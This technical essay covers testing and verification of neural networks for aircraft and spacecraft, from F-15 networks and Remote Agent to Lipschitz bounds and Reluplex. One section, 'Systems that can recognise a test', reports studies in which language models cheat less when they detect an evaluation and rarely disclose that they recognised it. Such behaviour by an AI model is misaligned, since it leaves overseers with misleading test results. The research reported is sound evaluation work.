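Those six hours of testing establish a limit per evaluation, but the aviation target is per flight hour. A network that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 evaluations an hour, so one failure in a billion evaluations could mean one every 28,000 hours. Allowing only one failure per billion hours requires an ε of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴. (The patent application gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) The test would then take 24 years on one processor, or about nine days on a thousand. That much computing is demanding but feasible, while 340,000 years of flying is not.

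Zakrzewski suggests that the conversion may be too strict, because later processing could filter out an isolated bad output. If it took three bad outputs in a row to do harm, and they were independent, a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per evaluation would be enough. But successive inputs are not independent, as Zakrzewski concedes in the application. An aircraft's speed and altitude hardly change in a tenth of a second, so a second bad output will usually follow the first.

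The greater weakness is φ, the model that supplies the correct answers. Zakrzewski argues that regulators should accept random testing because φ is only an approximation, and a further uncertainty of one in a billion adds little to its error. This is a fair defence of the method, but it also means that the one-in-a-billion figure does not measure the risk in flight if φ is wrong, as it was about the F-15's nozzles.

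### Errors in the operational profile

Before an aircraft or spacecraft has flown, its operational profile is an estimate. In *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs. testing accuracy*, Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996) investigated how much errors in that estimate matter. They used a software system whose faults they already knew, so they could compare its actual reliability with the predictions of several reliability growth models, and repeated the comparison with different profiles. According to Menzies and Pecheur, these were an original profile and three altered ones with progressively larger errors. The errors made an obvious difference after a small number of tests, but the results converged above 100 tests, and the effect was negligible after 1,000.

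A likely reason is that testers remove the faults they find. Suppose a fault affects 5 percent of inputs in real use but only 1 percent under the wrong profile. Testers have a 95 percent chance of finding it within about 60 tests using the right profile and about 300 using the wrong one. By 1,000 tests they will almost certainly have found it with either profile, and once they fix it, the error in the wrong profile no longer has any effect.

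Menzies and Pecheur doubted that this would hold for complex AI. They thought it reasonable to assume that a more complex system would need exponentially more tests to make up for a wrong profile, though they had no measurements to support this. Projects often cannot run that many tests. Remote Agent, an AI system that controlled a NASA spacecraft in 1999, went through about 611 documented tests before launch. About 569 of them used simulations that ran faster than real time, and only one used the actual spacecraft.

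There are also reasons specific to frozen networks. A network has no separate faults for testers to remove one by one. And the experiment concerned faults common enough to appear within 1,000 tests, while a safety target may depend on conditions that occur once in a million. For a fixed system, more tests do not cancel an error in the profile at all. If some inputs are up to k times as common in use as in the tests, the zero-failure bound becomes

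q < 3k/n

Suppose engineers draw tests evenly from the flight envelope, but the aircraft spends half its time in 1 percent of it. Then k is at least 50, and 3,000 passes support a limit of 5 percent instead of 0.1 percent. If the tests leave out a condition that occurs in use, k is infinite and the passes support no limit.

### Systems that can recognise a test

The F-15 network received only eight numbers, which could not show whether it was running in an aircraft or in a laboratory. A large language model with frozen weights also responds only to its input, but that input may be many pages of text containing clues that the situation is artificial. Researchers call a model's ability to pick up such clues *evaluation awareness*. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activations of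 any of the six models studied. This alone does not show that the difference affects what the models do.

In a study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) directly measured how safely agents respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models succeeded less often in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate, but telling it what the evaluation was testing changed the rate considerably. A false description of the objective moved the rate in the opposite direction from a true one.

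The error can also make the model look better than it is. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs on a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The rate fell to 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The post covers a few days' work, which its author calls very tentative.

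In terms of the bound, test inputs with such clues come from a different profile, and k can be infinite even though the weights are frozen. If every test of Fable 5.2 had included the extra line, more runs would have measured the 7 percent more precisely but would not have helped to estimate the 34 percent. Testers also cannot solve the problem by discarding the runs in which a model mentions being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

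Engineers can narrow the gap by drawing tests from records of real use, which brings k back towards 1. They then need an oracle for situations that nobody designed, and the 3/n limit still applies. If a situation arises once in a million uses, they must examine about three million records to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

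## Spacecraft and robots outside the tested conditions

Much of engineering relies on testing under conditions at least as demanding as those in use. If a bracket that will carry 200 kilograms holds 500 in a test, engineers can infer that it will also hold any lighter load. They cannot make the same inference about a neural network. Its error at Mach 1.6 puts no limit on its error at Mach 1.2, and often the conditions cannot be ranked by difficulty on a single scale.

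Suppose that a robot arm one metre long holds a 2-kilogram tool at its tip, and that engineers on Earth train a network to compute the shoulder torque from the arm's position and speed. When the arm is horizontal, holding up the tool takes 19.6 newton-metres. In orbit the tool is weightless and no longer needs this torque, but the frozen network still outputs 19.6 newton-metres, and the arm swings away from its target unless another part of the controller corrects it.

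Spacecraft and planetary robots often meet conditions that nobody could reproduce on the ground. Their joints wear and their thrusters fail long after the last test, and human help arrives late. According to Menzies and Pecheur, NASA's probe Deep Space One was 60 million miles from Earth when it tried out experimental control software in May 1999. At that distance, a radio message and its reply took nearly 11 minutes. A controller running 40 times a second, like the F-15 network, would produce about 26,000 outputs in that time.

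### Remote Agent's tests

In Remote Agent, the software on Deep Space One, a planner turned goals, such as photographing certain asteroids, into a timetable. A program called the executive carried out the timetable by sending commands to the spacecraft, and a diagnosis program identified faults by comparing sensor readings with a model of the hardware. Remote Agent was not a neural network, but it is relevant here because its team counted its tests, and the count shows how few realistic tests a space mission allows.

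Menzies and Pecheur list about 611 documented tests in seven stages. The team's own account, by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, in *Remote Agent Experiment*, differs in some details:

| Test bed | Hardware | Speed relative to real time | Tests in Menzies and Pecheur | Tests in Bernard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unix workstation | Simulated | 35 times | 269 | About 269, for each of 6 releases |
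| "Babybed" | Simulated | 7 times | About 300 | More than 300, for each of 6 releases |
| "Radbed" | Simulated | Same | About 20 | No separate count |
| "Papabed" | Simulated | Same | 10 | 10, once |
| "Hotbench" | Flight spares | Same | 10 | 10, for each of 2 releases |
| DS1 Testbed | Flight spares | Same | 1 | 2, on the final release |
| Spacecraft | Actual | Same | 1 | None before the experiment |

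By the first count, 599 of the 611 tests ran on simulated hardware, 11 ran on flight spares with all the flight software, and one, the mission itself, ran on the actual satellite. Pecheur and Nelson agree with the team that two tests ran on the DS1 Testbed, so the correct number for flight spares is probably 12.

Menzies and Pecheur call these pre-launch tests, but that is true only of the early stages. Deep Space One launched in October 1998. Remote Agent first ran on Papabed that November, on Hotbench in March 1999 and on the DS1 Testbed in April, so every test with the real flight software took place after launch.

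The team made roughly 3,450 runs, including repeats for new releases, and 22 of them used flight-spare hardware. The realistic test beds were shared with the rest of the mission, were difficult to set up and could not run faster than real time. The team once completed only ten tests in four weeks on Hotbench. It therefore tested a wide range of faults on the cheap simulators and the most likely ones on Papabed, and used the flight spares only for normal operation and a few safety and timing checks.

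Bernard and colleagues justified this by pointing out that Remote Agent exchanged the same kinds of message with the rest of the spacecraft on every test bed, and that only the replies became more realistic. This is a good argument for using a simulator to test decisions, such as the planner's response to a stuck switch, but a much weaker one for using it to test for faults that depend on exact timing.

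The expected conditions also changed during testing. The team tested with a six-day scenario until March 1999, when mission managers limited how long Remote Agent could run the ion engine. The team then switched to a two-day scenario. Some quantities, including the time the spacecraft needed to turn, had different ranges from those assumed in the planner's tests. Many new problems appeared in the last four months, after formal testing of the planner had ended. In most of them, the planner worked correctly but could not find a plan in the time allowed.

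By then, repairing a fault had become risky because the team no longer had time to repeat all the tests. A board of senior staff rejected six of the last ten proposed code changes. It often preferred to fly with a known fault and restrict the scenario so that the fault would not matter. The F-15 team had similarly narrowed the range of flight conditions for networks with large errors.

### The deadlock in flight

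Remote Agent took control on Monday 17 May 1999, shortly after 11 a.m. California time. From the start, its planner searched for longer than it had in a supposedly identical ground test the day before. The team later found that the spacecraft had a different file of asteroid targets from the one used in the test, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem. The planner handled that difference, but at about 7 the next morning the team realised that Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine as planned.

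Two threads of the executive (parts of a program that run at the same time) were each waiting for the other. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain this kind of error with an example from another part of the executive:

1. A thread checks whether anything has changed since it last looked, and finds that nothing has.
2. It therefore decides to sleep until a signal arrives.
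3. Before it falls asleep, something changes and the signal arrives.
4. The thread goes to sleep anyway, having missed the signal.

In flight, the second thread was waiting for the first, so neither could continue. Putting the check and the sleep in a "critical section", which other threads cannot interrupt, fixes the fault. Without a critical section, a black-box test exposes the fault only if the signal arrives in the brief gap between the check and the sleep.

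Havelund and colleagues report that the deadlock had never occurred in more than 300 hours of testing on the mission's flight-system test bed. By the zero-failure bound, that record is compatible with a failure rate as high as one per 100 hours, which would give an 18 percent chance of a failure in the first 20 hours of flight. The deadlock could therefore have occurred in flight even if flight conditions were typical of the tests.

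Nicola Muscettola of the Remote Agent team told McHale, a journalist at *Military & Aerospace Electronics*, that the bug had not appeared in about 3,000 runs on Earth. But if that figure includes the repeated tests in the table, about 1,600 of the runs tested only the planner, while the fault was in the executive, and most of the others ran on Babybed. Babybed had a different processor from the spacecraft and a simulated clock, so the threads may not have had the same timing as in flight.

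Model checking had come close to preventing the failure. In 1997, Havelund and colleagues applied it to part of the executive and found five errors, one with the same structure as the later deadlock. The developers fixed those errors, but the same mistake remained in a part that the model did not cover.

The team soon wrote a repair, but mission managers decided against sending it because nobody had tested it enough. Remote Agent ran a new six-hour scenario that Friday with the fault still in place, since the fault seemed unlikely to recur, and it did not. A lost message left Remote Agent with a wrong estimate of the ion engine's state. This did no harm, but Bernard and colleagues never found the cause. Across the two flights, the software met all of its test objectives.

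### A good fit on one set of data

For a network, unfamiliar conditions mean inputs or relationships that the training data did not contain. The loss of accuracy can be large. In Menzies and Pecheur's example, the correlation between a decision tree's estimates and the true cost of software projects fell from 0.82 to below 0.25 on other data. The original study, Srinivasan and Fisher's *Machine Learning Approaches to Estimating Software Development Effort*, trained the tree and a neural network on 63 past projects and tested them on 15 from a separate collection. Srinivasan and Fisher found both methods competitive with conventional estimates on one data set, but sensitive to the data used for training. They gave the same warning about any model built from historical records.

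The drop has two possible causes, which cannot be separated using these figures. The 0.82 was measured on the training data, so part of the drop may be due to overfitting, which a test on held-out projects from the first collection would have exposed. The rest would be due to a real difference between the two collections, which held-out data from the first could not have revealed. For a network trained on one robot arm, held-out data corresponds to new movements by the same arm, and the second collection corresponds to another arm with stiffer joints. Engineers who test only new movements by the first arm have no basis for predicting how the network will perform on the second.

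### Clamping the inputs

Mackall and colleagues wanted engineers to check the F-15's wind-tunnel data for gaps and the network's output for unexpected jumps between known points. Those checks apply inside the tested range. Outside it, the F-15 software relied on *clamping*, which forced each input into the permitted range. When the aircraft flew faster than Mach 1.6, for example, the network still received Mach 1.6.

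An invented example shows what this prevents. Suppose that, with the other inputs constant, the network computes a derivative from the Mach number M as

y = 0.014 + 0.01 tanh(10(M − 1.9))

Up to Mach 1.6 the tanh term is almost exactly −1, so the output stays at about 0.004. The term changes sharply only around Mach 1.9. Training has no reason to remove it, because it causes no error on the training data, and no test inside the range will detect it. Suppose that the true derivative is also 0.004 up to Mach 1.6 and then falls slowly:

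| Mach number | True value | Network without clamping | Network with clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.0040 | 0.0040 | 0.0040 |
| 1.8 | 0.0035 | 0.0064 | 0.0040 |
| 2.0 | 0.0030 | 0.0216 | 0.0040 |

At Mach 2 the unclamped output is seven times the correct value, so a controller that divides by it would move the control surface a seventh as far as it should. The clamped output is about a third too large, so the surface would move about three-quarters of the required distance.

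However, the clamped output is the same at Mach 2 as at Mach 1.6, so the controller cannot distinguish a tested value from a guess. Clamping can also hide a broken sensor. If the aircraft is flying at Mach 0.8 and the sensor reports Mach 2.5, clamping turns an obviously wrong reading into a permitted one, and the network returns a plausible derivative for Mach 1.6. Without clamping, an extreme output might have triggered the safety monitor. A simple improvement would be to send the controller a warning flag whenever the software clamps an input.

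Clamping each input separately also lets bad combinations through. The F-15 specification allowed speeds down to Mach 0.2 and altitudes up to 50,000 feet, but an F-15 cannot stay in level flight at both limits at once. The software's limit on angle of attack depended on speed and altitude, which excluded some combinations. Writing such a rule by hand for every group of inputs soon becomes impractical.

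### Detecting unfamiliar data

A *novelty detector* draws a boundary around all the inputs together. It learns the boundary from normal data alone, which helps because engineers can record plenty of normal flight but cannot collect an example of every possible failure. In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues used a method called *support vector data description* to build one for the F-15's online learning network.

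In its simplest form, the method finds the smallest sphere that contains every normal data point xᵢ. It looks for a centre a and a radius R that

minimise R², subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² for every i

The centre is a weighted average of the data, a = Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ, in which the weights αᵢ are never negative and add up to 1. Most weights are zero. Only points on the surface of the sphere can have a positive weight, so the detector needs to store only those. It accepts a new point z if z lies inside the sphere and otherwise reports it as novel.

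Real flight data rarely fill a sphere. Liu and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of two points with a *kernel*, K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/s²), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The detector then accepts z if

1 − 2 Σᵢ αᵢK(z, xᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ R²

The constant s determines how closely the boundary follows the data. In an example with only two normal points, at Mach 0.6 and Mach 0.8, each point has a weight of one half. With s = 0.3, the left-hand side at Mach 0.7 is 0.03 and R² is 0.18, so the detector accepts Mach 0.7. With s = 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.77 and R² is 0.49, so the detector rejects Mach 0.7 as novel. It rejects Mach 0.85 at both settings.

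Whether Mach 0.7 should count as familiar depends on how much the aircraft's behaviour changes between 0.6 and 0.8, which the detector does not measure. With the detector, engineers don't need to write a rule for every combination of inputs, but they do need to validate its settings. Liu and colleagues say that the threshold for rejecting a point needs enough testing in each application.

They trained the detector on 40 seconds of normal simulated flight, sampled 20 times a second to give 800 data points. Each point combined sensor readings, such as speed and altitude, with the differences between the derivatives estimated in flight and the frozen network's values. They then simulated two failures, a left stabilator stuck at 3 degrees and the loss of half the right aileron, each about five seconds into a ten-second run. In both runs, the novelty score was highest after the failure. The missing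 aileron produced points further outside the boundary than the stuck stabilator.

These results show that the detector can respond to serious damage, but Liu and colleagues give no detection rate or false-alarm rate. At 20 data points a second, a detector that wrongly rejected one normal point in a thousand would raise 72 false alarms an hour. Forty seconds of flight also covers few speeds and altitudes, so a boundary drawn around that data might treat an ordinary climb as novel.

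Computing time was a further obstacle, since the standard calculation grows with the cube of the number of data points, n. In the dissertation *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, Liu (2005) divided the data into parts and combined the results, which reduced the growth to about n^(3/2) log n. For 800 points, that means a few hundred thousand steps instead of about 500 million, leaving aside constant factors. Liu reported that this made the detector fast enough for real-time use. Liu also added a "validity index" to each output of the learning network to warn where the network had seen little data or had not learned enough.

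A detector like this can also check the inputs to a frozen network, but it would often miss damage, because an aircraft with half an aileron missing can have ordinary values for all eight of the F-15 network's inputs. Liu and colleagues' detector was better able to detect damage because its data included the derivative errors, which change when the aircraft itself changes.

Menzies and Pecheur show results from a similar detector for normal flight and five failures in a flight simulator. Data from one failure lay mostly inside the familiar region, and they concluded that the learning system should be able to handle it. Alternatively, the detector's inputs may not have shown the failure at all, in which case the network would receive familiar inputs and return the wrong outputs.

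The system also needs a planned response to an alarm. Menzies and Pecheur suggest handing control to the pilot or, in a critical situation, ejecting. A spacecraft without a pilot needs a simpler controller that can keep it safe until people on Earth respond. Deep Space One had such an arrangement, and either its conventional software or a single command from the ground could switch Remote Agent off.

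### Monitoring a program while it runs

A *runtime monitor* checks a program's behaviour against rules as it runs. Menzies and Pecheur describe one that NASA researchers used to test K9, an experimental planetary rover with a conventional controller of about 35,000 lines of code. Each test was a flexible plan for the rover to carry out, and the researchers derived rules from the plan about what should happen and in what order. The monitor found a fault in how the controller interpreted plans. The same fault occurred in field tests before the developers fixed it.

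It is harder to write rules for the outputs of a learning network, because nobody knows the correct outputs in advance. Liu and colleagues instead monitored the learning process, using an idea from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. To show that a system settles at a particular state, one looks for a function V that is zero at that state, positive everywhere else nearby, and never increases as the system runs. If V always decreases until it reaches zero, the system approaches that state. The usual example is a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl, where V is the ball's energy.

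The F-15's online network stored what it learned in a set of linked nodes that moved towards the incoming data. Liu and colleagues defined four functions that compared distances within the network with distances in the data, so a high value meant the network did not yet represent the data well. In normal flight, none of the four had a large spike. All four rose sharply when the simulated stabilator jammed, then fell to nearly zero within about 50 frames, or 2.5 seconds. They took longer to fall after the loss of half the aileron.

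Liu and colleagues write that confidence in the network's output "diminishes drastically" during those seconds. An engineer can use the delay to decide whether the aircraft could safely wait that long. But the tests covered only two failures and one of the system's five online networks. A low value also shows only that the network has fitted the data it received. If parameter identification had consistently supplied bad estimates, the functions would still have fallen towards zero as the network learned those estimates.

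### Damage and relearning

These monitors have nothing to measure in a frozen network, because its weights do not change. The network also has no input for damage, so it keeps returning the derivatives of an intact aircraft. If damage to the tail reduces a control derivative from 0.010 to 0.006, a controller that divides by the network's value of 0.010 moves the surface only 60 percent as far as it should. Feedback may make up some of the shortfall, but training the network further on the intact aircraft cannot reduce it.

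Letting the network learn in flight could correct the derivative, but Menzies and Pecheur point out that adaptation may make any earlier certification obsolete. An adapted network computes a different function from the one tested. The first F-15 design limited this problem by keeping the frozen network unchanged and adding to its output a correction learned by an online network. Test results for the frozen network remained valid, but the controller used the sum, which nobody could test in advance for every correction the online network might learn.

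Engineers could restrict the correction, say to 10 percent of the frozen value, and test the controller on the ground at both extremes. These tests would cover the largest and smallest sums the controller could receive, though intermediate values would still need checking. But the most useful corrections may be large. The F-15's nozzle error required a change of more than 50 percent in one derivative, so a 10 percent limit would have blocked most of the needed correction.

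Retraining on the ground and uploading new weights avoids learning in flight, but it requires data about the damage and time for new tests. Deep Space One's managers would not accept a small repair to a known fault after a single night of testing. New weights can change the network's output for every input, so they would need more testing than that repair, on the same overbooked test beds.

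## From tested points to whole regions of input

An engineer who sends new weights to a spacecraft needs to know that they are right for every input in the operating range, but every test described so far checks only single points. Between two points that pass, the network could in principle return anything. Engineers in the early 2000s had two ways to deal with this. They could measure how steeply the output changes at each tested point and test more densely where it is steep, or they could prove a limit on the steepness everywhere, so that each passed test also covers a small region around the tested point.

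### Measuring the slope

The slope of a function with several inputs and outputs is a table of numbers called the *Jacobian*. Each entry gives the change in one output per unit change in one input. For the one-layer tanh network, the entry for input j is

∂y/∂xⱼ = Σᵢ vᵢ wᵢⱼ (1 − tanh²(wᵢ·x + bᵢ))

The last factor is 1 where a hidden unit's total is zero, and it falls towards 0 as the tanh curve flattens. A unit therefore adds much to the slope only near the middle of its curve.

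In his appendix to the report by Mackall and colleagues, Schumann treats a high slope as a warning sign, because a very sensitive network can make a control system unstable, or at least rough. His example is a function of two inputs with two nearly flat areas and a sharp step between them, as might occur where an aircraft passes the speed of sound. He trained a network with eight hidden units on 656 evenly spaced points and plotted its Jacobian, which showed low sensitivity in the flat areas and high sensitivity along the step. He strongly advised analyzing the step closely.

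He also proposed using the slope to decide where to test. If engineers accept a change of 0.01 in the output between a tested point and its surroundings, one test covers a distance of 0.02 where the slope is 0.5, but only 0.001 where the slope is 10. With two inputs, the steep area needs 400 times as many tests as a flat area of the same size. An even grid would waste most of its points on the flat areas. For the F-15, this rule would probably have put many tests near Mach 1, which the perturbation study left out.

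Schumann's calculation uses the weights, so it is not black-box testing. The main text by Mackall and colleagues describes a cruder version that needs only the outputs. The tester changes one input slightly and divides the resulting change in the output by the change in the input. This takes one extra run per input at each point. Mackall and colleagues wanted engineers to do this between the points of the wind-tunnel data, and along the whole boundary of the input range instead of only at its corners and midpoints.

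Neither version proves anything about the space between tests. Schumann writes that engineers can "guarantee" correct behaviour around a tested point, but only on the assumption that the learned function has no abrupt changes, which is the very thing in doubt. Take an invented network with one input and two hidden units:

y = 0.2 + 0.05 tanh(2000(x − 0.503)) − 0.05 tanh(2000(x − 0.507))

At x = 0.50 and x = 0.51 the output is within a millionth of 0.2, and the slope is below 0.003. An engineer who checked the output and slope at both points would see a flat line, but at x = 0.505 the output is 0.3. Training would be unlikely to produce weights as large as 2,000, but the engineer cannot rule them out from the tests. Any assumption that excludes such a peak between tested points has to come from the weights.

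### A limit that holds everywhere

A function's *Lipschitz constant* is an upper limit on how much its output can change per unit change of input. For the tanh network, engineers can calculate one directly from the weights:

1. The tanh curve is never steeper than 1. If a hidden unit's total changes by some amount, its output changes by no more than that.
2. If no input moves by more than h, the total of unit i changes by at most ‖wᵢ‖h, where ‖wᵢ‖ is the sum of the absolute values of its input weights.
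3. The network multiplies that unit's output by vᵢ and adds up the results, so y changes by at most Lh, where L = Σᵢ |vᵢ|‖wᵢ‖.

The constants bᵢ and c shift the curves without making them steeper, so they don't affect L. For the invented network, L is 0.05 × 2000 + 0.05 × 2000 = 200. With tests 0.01 apart, the output halfway between them could differ from 0.2 by as much as 1, so an engineer would know that the tests were too far apart. The network's true maximum slope is about 100. The formula gives twice that because it treats both units as steepest at the same input, when one is steepest at 0.503 and the other at 0.507.

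To check accuracy, engineers also need a constant for the function that the network replaces. Call the network f, the correct function φ, and their constants L_f and L_φ. The error f − φ cannot change faster than the two constants combined. Engineers divide the input range into equal cells, test the centre of each, and know that for every x in the cell

|f(x) − φ(x)| ≤ |error at the centre| + (L_f + L_φ)h

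where h is half the width of the cell. Suppose the requirement allows an error of 0.05, and no centre has an error above 0.04. The remaining 0.01 is the allowance for what might happen between centres.

If the engineers have scaled every input to run from 0 to 1 and the combined constant is 4, then 4h must be at most 0.01. So h is 0.0025, each cell is 0.005 wide, and each input needs 200 cells. At 20 million evaluations a second, the speed that Zakrzewski assumed for a computer of 2004, the work grows like this:

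| Inputs | Cells to test | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 million | 0.4 seconds |
| 4 | 1.6 billion | 80 seconds |
| 5 | 320 billion | 4.4 hours |
| 8 | 2.6 billion billion | About 4,000 years |

McDonnell Douglas had split the F-15 network into 34 small ones, which would have made this check practical. A single network with all eight inputs would have taken far too long to cover. One processor could have covered all 34 small networks in just over six days at these settings, even if each had taken five inputs, the most that any of them did. Halving the allowance to 0.005 would multiply the work for a five-input network by 32.

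How distance is measured affects the count. The calculation above measures it by the largest change in any one input. With ordinary straight-line distance, ‖wᵢ‖ becomes the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is smaller, but the distance from the centre of a cell to its corner grows from the half-width h to √d × h, where d is the number of inputs. For five inputs, that is 2.24 times the half-width. Using the smaller constant without the larger distance gives a guarantee that does not hold.

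### Zakrzewski's method for lookup tables

Zakrzewski (2001), in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy*, published a method of this kind for networks that replace large lookup tables. The full derivation is in Zakrzewski's patent, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*. Zakrzewski argues there that a trained, frozen, feed-forward network should be no harder to certify than a table, because even if training is unpredictable, engineers can ignore it and check the finished function. The one real difference is that a table's limits can be read from its entries. A table interpolates between entries, so its output within a cell stays between the lowest and highest corner values. A network's weights do not directly show its highest and lowest outputs, so Zakrzewski set out to calculate them.

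The patent puts the tests at the corners of the cells instead of the centres. With one input, each test confines the output to a cone, because the output cannot change faster than the Lipschitz constant allows. The true curve must lie where the cones from neighbouring points overlap. If the outputs at x = 0.50 and x = 0.51 are 0.20 and 0.22, and the constant is 4, the output between them cannot go below 0.19 or above 0.23. With more inputs, the method averages the outputs at all the corners of a cell, then adds or subtracts the constant times an average distance to get the upper or lower bound.

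For the error between network and table, Zakrzewski also used the slopes at the corners and a limit on how fast the slopes can change. That is a large improvement. In a simplified version with the test at the centre, the bound becomes

|error in the cell| ≤ |error at the centre| + Sh + ½K′h²

where S adds up the differences between the slopes of the network and the table at the centre, and K′ limits how fast those differences can grow. Suppose S is never more than 0.2 and K′ is 40. Keeping the last two terms within the same allowance of 0.01 takes only 28 cells per input, or about 17 million tests for five inputs instead of 320 billion. Even eight inputs come down to about 380 billion, which is a matter of hours, though each test takes longer because it includes the slopes.

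A good fit makes this possible, because S is small only where the network's slopes match the table's. The F-15's CZ2 table turned sharply at 5 degrees of sideslip. A smooth network that rounds off such a corner will have the wrong slope on both sides of it, so the cells there would have to be smaller. The patent also requires the test cells to line up with the table's cells, because the table would have no single slope within a test cell that contained a corner.

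If the calculated limit exceeds the requirement, the network may still be accurate, because the constants may be too cautious. Zakrzewski suggests two remedies. Engineers can use smaller cells for some or all of the inputs and keep the results they already have. They can also calculate a separate constant for each cell, since most hidden units are far from their steepest point in any small region. In the invented network, the separate constants would show that the function is practically flat outside a narrow strip around the bump. This is Schumann's adaptive testing with a calculation in place of the smoothness assumption.

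The method still becomes impractical as inputs are added. Zakrzewski estimated a running time of just under ten days for ten inputs with only 20 intervals each. Networks that receive delayed copies of their inputs to respond to recent history can easily exceed that number, since five measurements at three moments make 15 inputs. Zakrzewski therefore turned to random testing in 2004, although random tests could miss the invented bump if the inputs that trigger it were rare enough.

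### Fuel gauges and the FAA

Zakrzewski's employer, Goodrich, wanted to use the method for fuel gauges. Because a fuel tank has an awkward shape and the aircraft tilts, the gauge has to calculate the quantity of fuel from several sensor readings. Engineers had usually done this with a lookup table. A later report for the FAA describes how Goodrich and Barron Associates, a research company in Virginia, instead trained a network on data from a detailed simulation of the fuel system. The network needed far less computing capacity than the table. It could also use the relationships between the sensors' readings, while the table treated each sensor as a separate dimension.

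Verification can use a grid with fewer dimensions when the sensor readings are related. The sensors may measure pressure, temperature, acceleration and the travel time of an ultrasonic pulse, so a grid over the readings of a dozen sensors would have twelve dimensions. According to the patent, however, a few underlying quantities determine all the readings. Its example has five: two angles for the aircraft's attitude, the height of the fuel surface, the fuel temperature and the size of the acceleration. Engineers can lay the grid over those five and use a simulation to calculate each sensor's reading. The constant for the simulation and network combined is at most the product of their separate constants.

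The error bound must also allow for sensor noise. If the network's constant is 4 and noise never changes a scaled input by more than 0.001, the noise can add at most 0.004 to the error. The guarantee depends on that noise limit and on the simulation of the sensors. Zakrzewski accepts that certifying the network may therefore require certifying the simulation and the physical sensors too.

In *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski extended the approach to networks with several layers whose units compute polynomials instead of tanh. They wrote that the method was the basis of a software tool that the FAA was then qualifying. Under DO-178B, a tool that replaces a required check must be qualified, with evidence that it is reliable, because a fault in the tool could lead to a faulty network being approved.

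It is not clear that the tool ever completed this process. The later FAA report on the fuel gauge describes the training and says that the companies had developed ways to guarantee that the network's nonlinearities stayed within acceptable limits, but it does not mention the tool's qualification. The report does support the patent's central argument. It says that because the network was fixed before use, operating it raises much the same concerns as operating a conventional gauge, provided that its nonlinear behaviour has been thoroughly reviewed, which the report calls a critical task.

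### From bounds to automated proof

There was little interest in such proofs for the rest of the decade. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) traces the subject back to Zakrzewski's work and to other efforts motivated by avionics. According to that paper, engineers had mostly confined neural networks to systems without safety requirements because they lacked effective ways to guarantee correct behaviour. In 2016 a blogger investigated whether that had changed since Taylor and colleagues' 2003 review. The first relevant paper the blogger found in the software verification literature, according to *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016), was one that Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published in 2010.

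*Abstraction* means replacing a function that is hard to reason about with a simpler one that allows more outcomes. Suppose that y = 2 tanh(u), that u runs from 0 to 0.5, and that y must never exceed 1. A crude abstraction uses only the fact that tanh(u) is between 0 and 0.77 whenever u is between 0 and 1. Then y could reach 1.54, and a verification program might report a failure at u = 0.4. The program then evaluates the real function at u = 0.4. A value above 1 would be an actual fault, but the value is 0.76, so the program discards the false alarm. In the *refinement* step, it splits the interval from 0 to 1 in half. For u between 0 and 0.5, tanh(u) is at most 0.47, so y is at most 0.94 and the requirement holds for every u in the range.

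The discovery of *adversarial examples* in image classifiers brought many more researchers to the problem. The network misclassifies these inputs even though they differ only slightly from ones it classifies correctly. The invented bump between 0.50 and 0.51 is the same phenomenon in a network with one input. An image classifier has many thousands of inputs, so no grid of test points could cover even the immediate surroundings of one image.

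By then most networks used a simpler unit than tanh, the *rectified linear unit* or ReLU, which outputs its total if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units consists of flat pieces. Once someone fixes which units are on and which are off, the output is a linear function of the inputs, and standard methods can find its maximum exactly. Take

y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

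with both inputs between 0 and 0.8, and the requirement that y never exceeds 1. If only the first unit is on, y is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0.8. If only the second is on, y is x₂ − x₁, again at most 0.8. If both are off, y is 0, and both can never be on together. This proves the requirement for every input without running a single test. A program that merely noted that each unit lies between 0 and 0.8 would have calculated a maximum of 1.6 and failed to prove it, because it would have ignored the fact that both units depend on the same inputs.

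With n units there are up to 2ⁿ patterns of on and off, so checking them all is feasible only for tiny networks. Reluplex, a program that Guy Katz and four colleagues published in 2017, starts by solving the linear part of the problem as if each unit's input and output were unrelated. It then repairs the units that break the ReLU rule one at a time, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only if repeated repairs fail.

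The test case, ACAS Xu, closely resembled the F-15's frozen network. It is a collision-avoidance system for drones that the FAA was developing. It chooses between five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The choice depends on the distance and direction of another aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Katz explains in the lecture slides *Verification of ML* (2018) that the developers compressed the original 2-gigabyte lookup table into 3 megabytes of neural networks. This was a reduction of more than six hundredfold, compared with about fiftyfold for McDonnell Douglas's tables in 1995.

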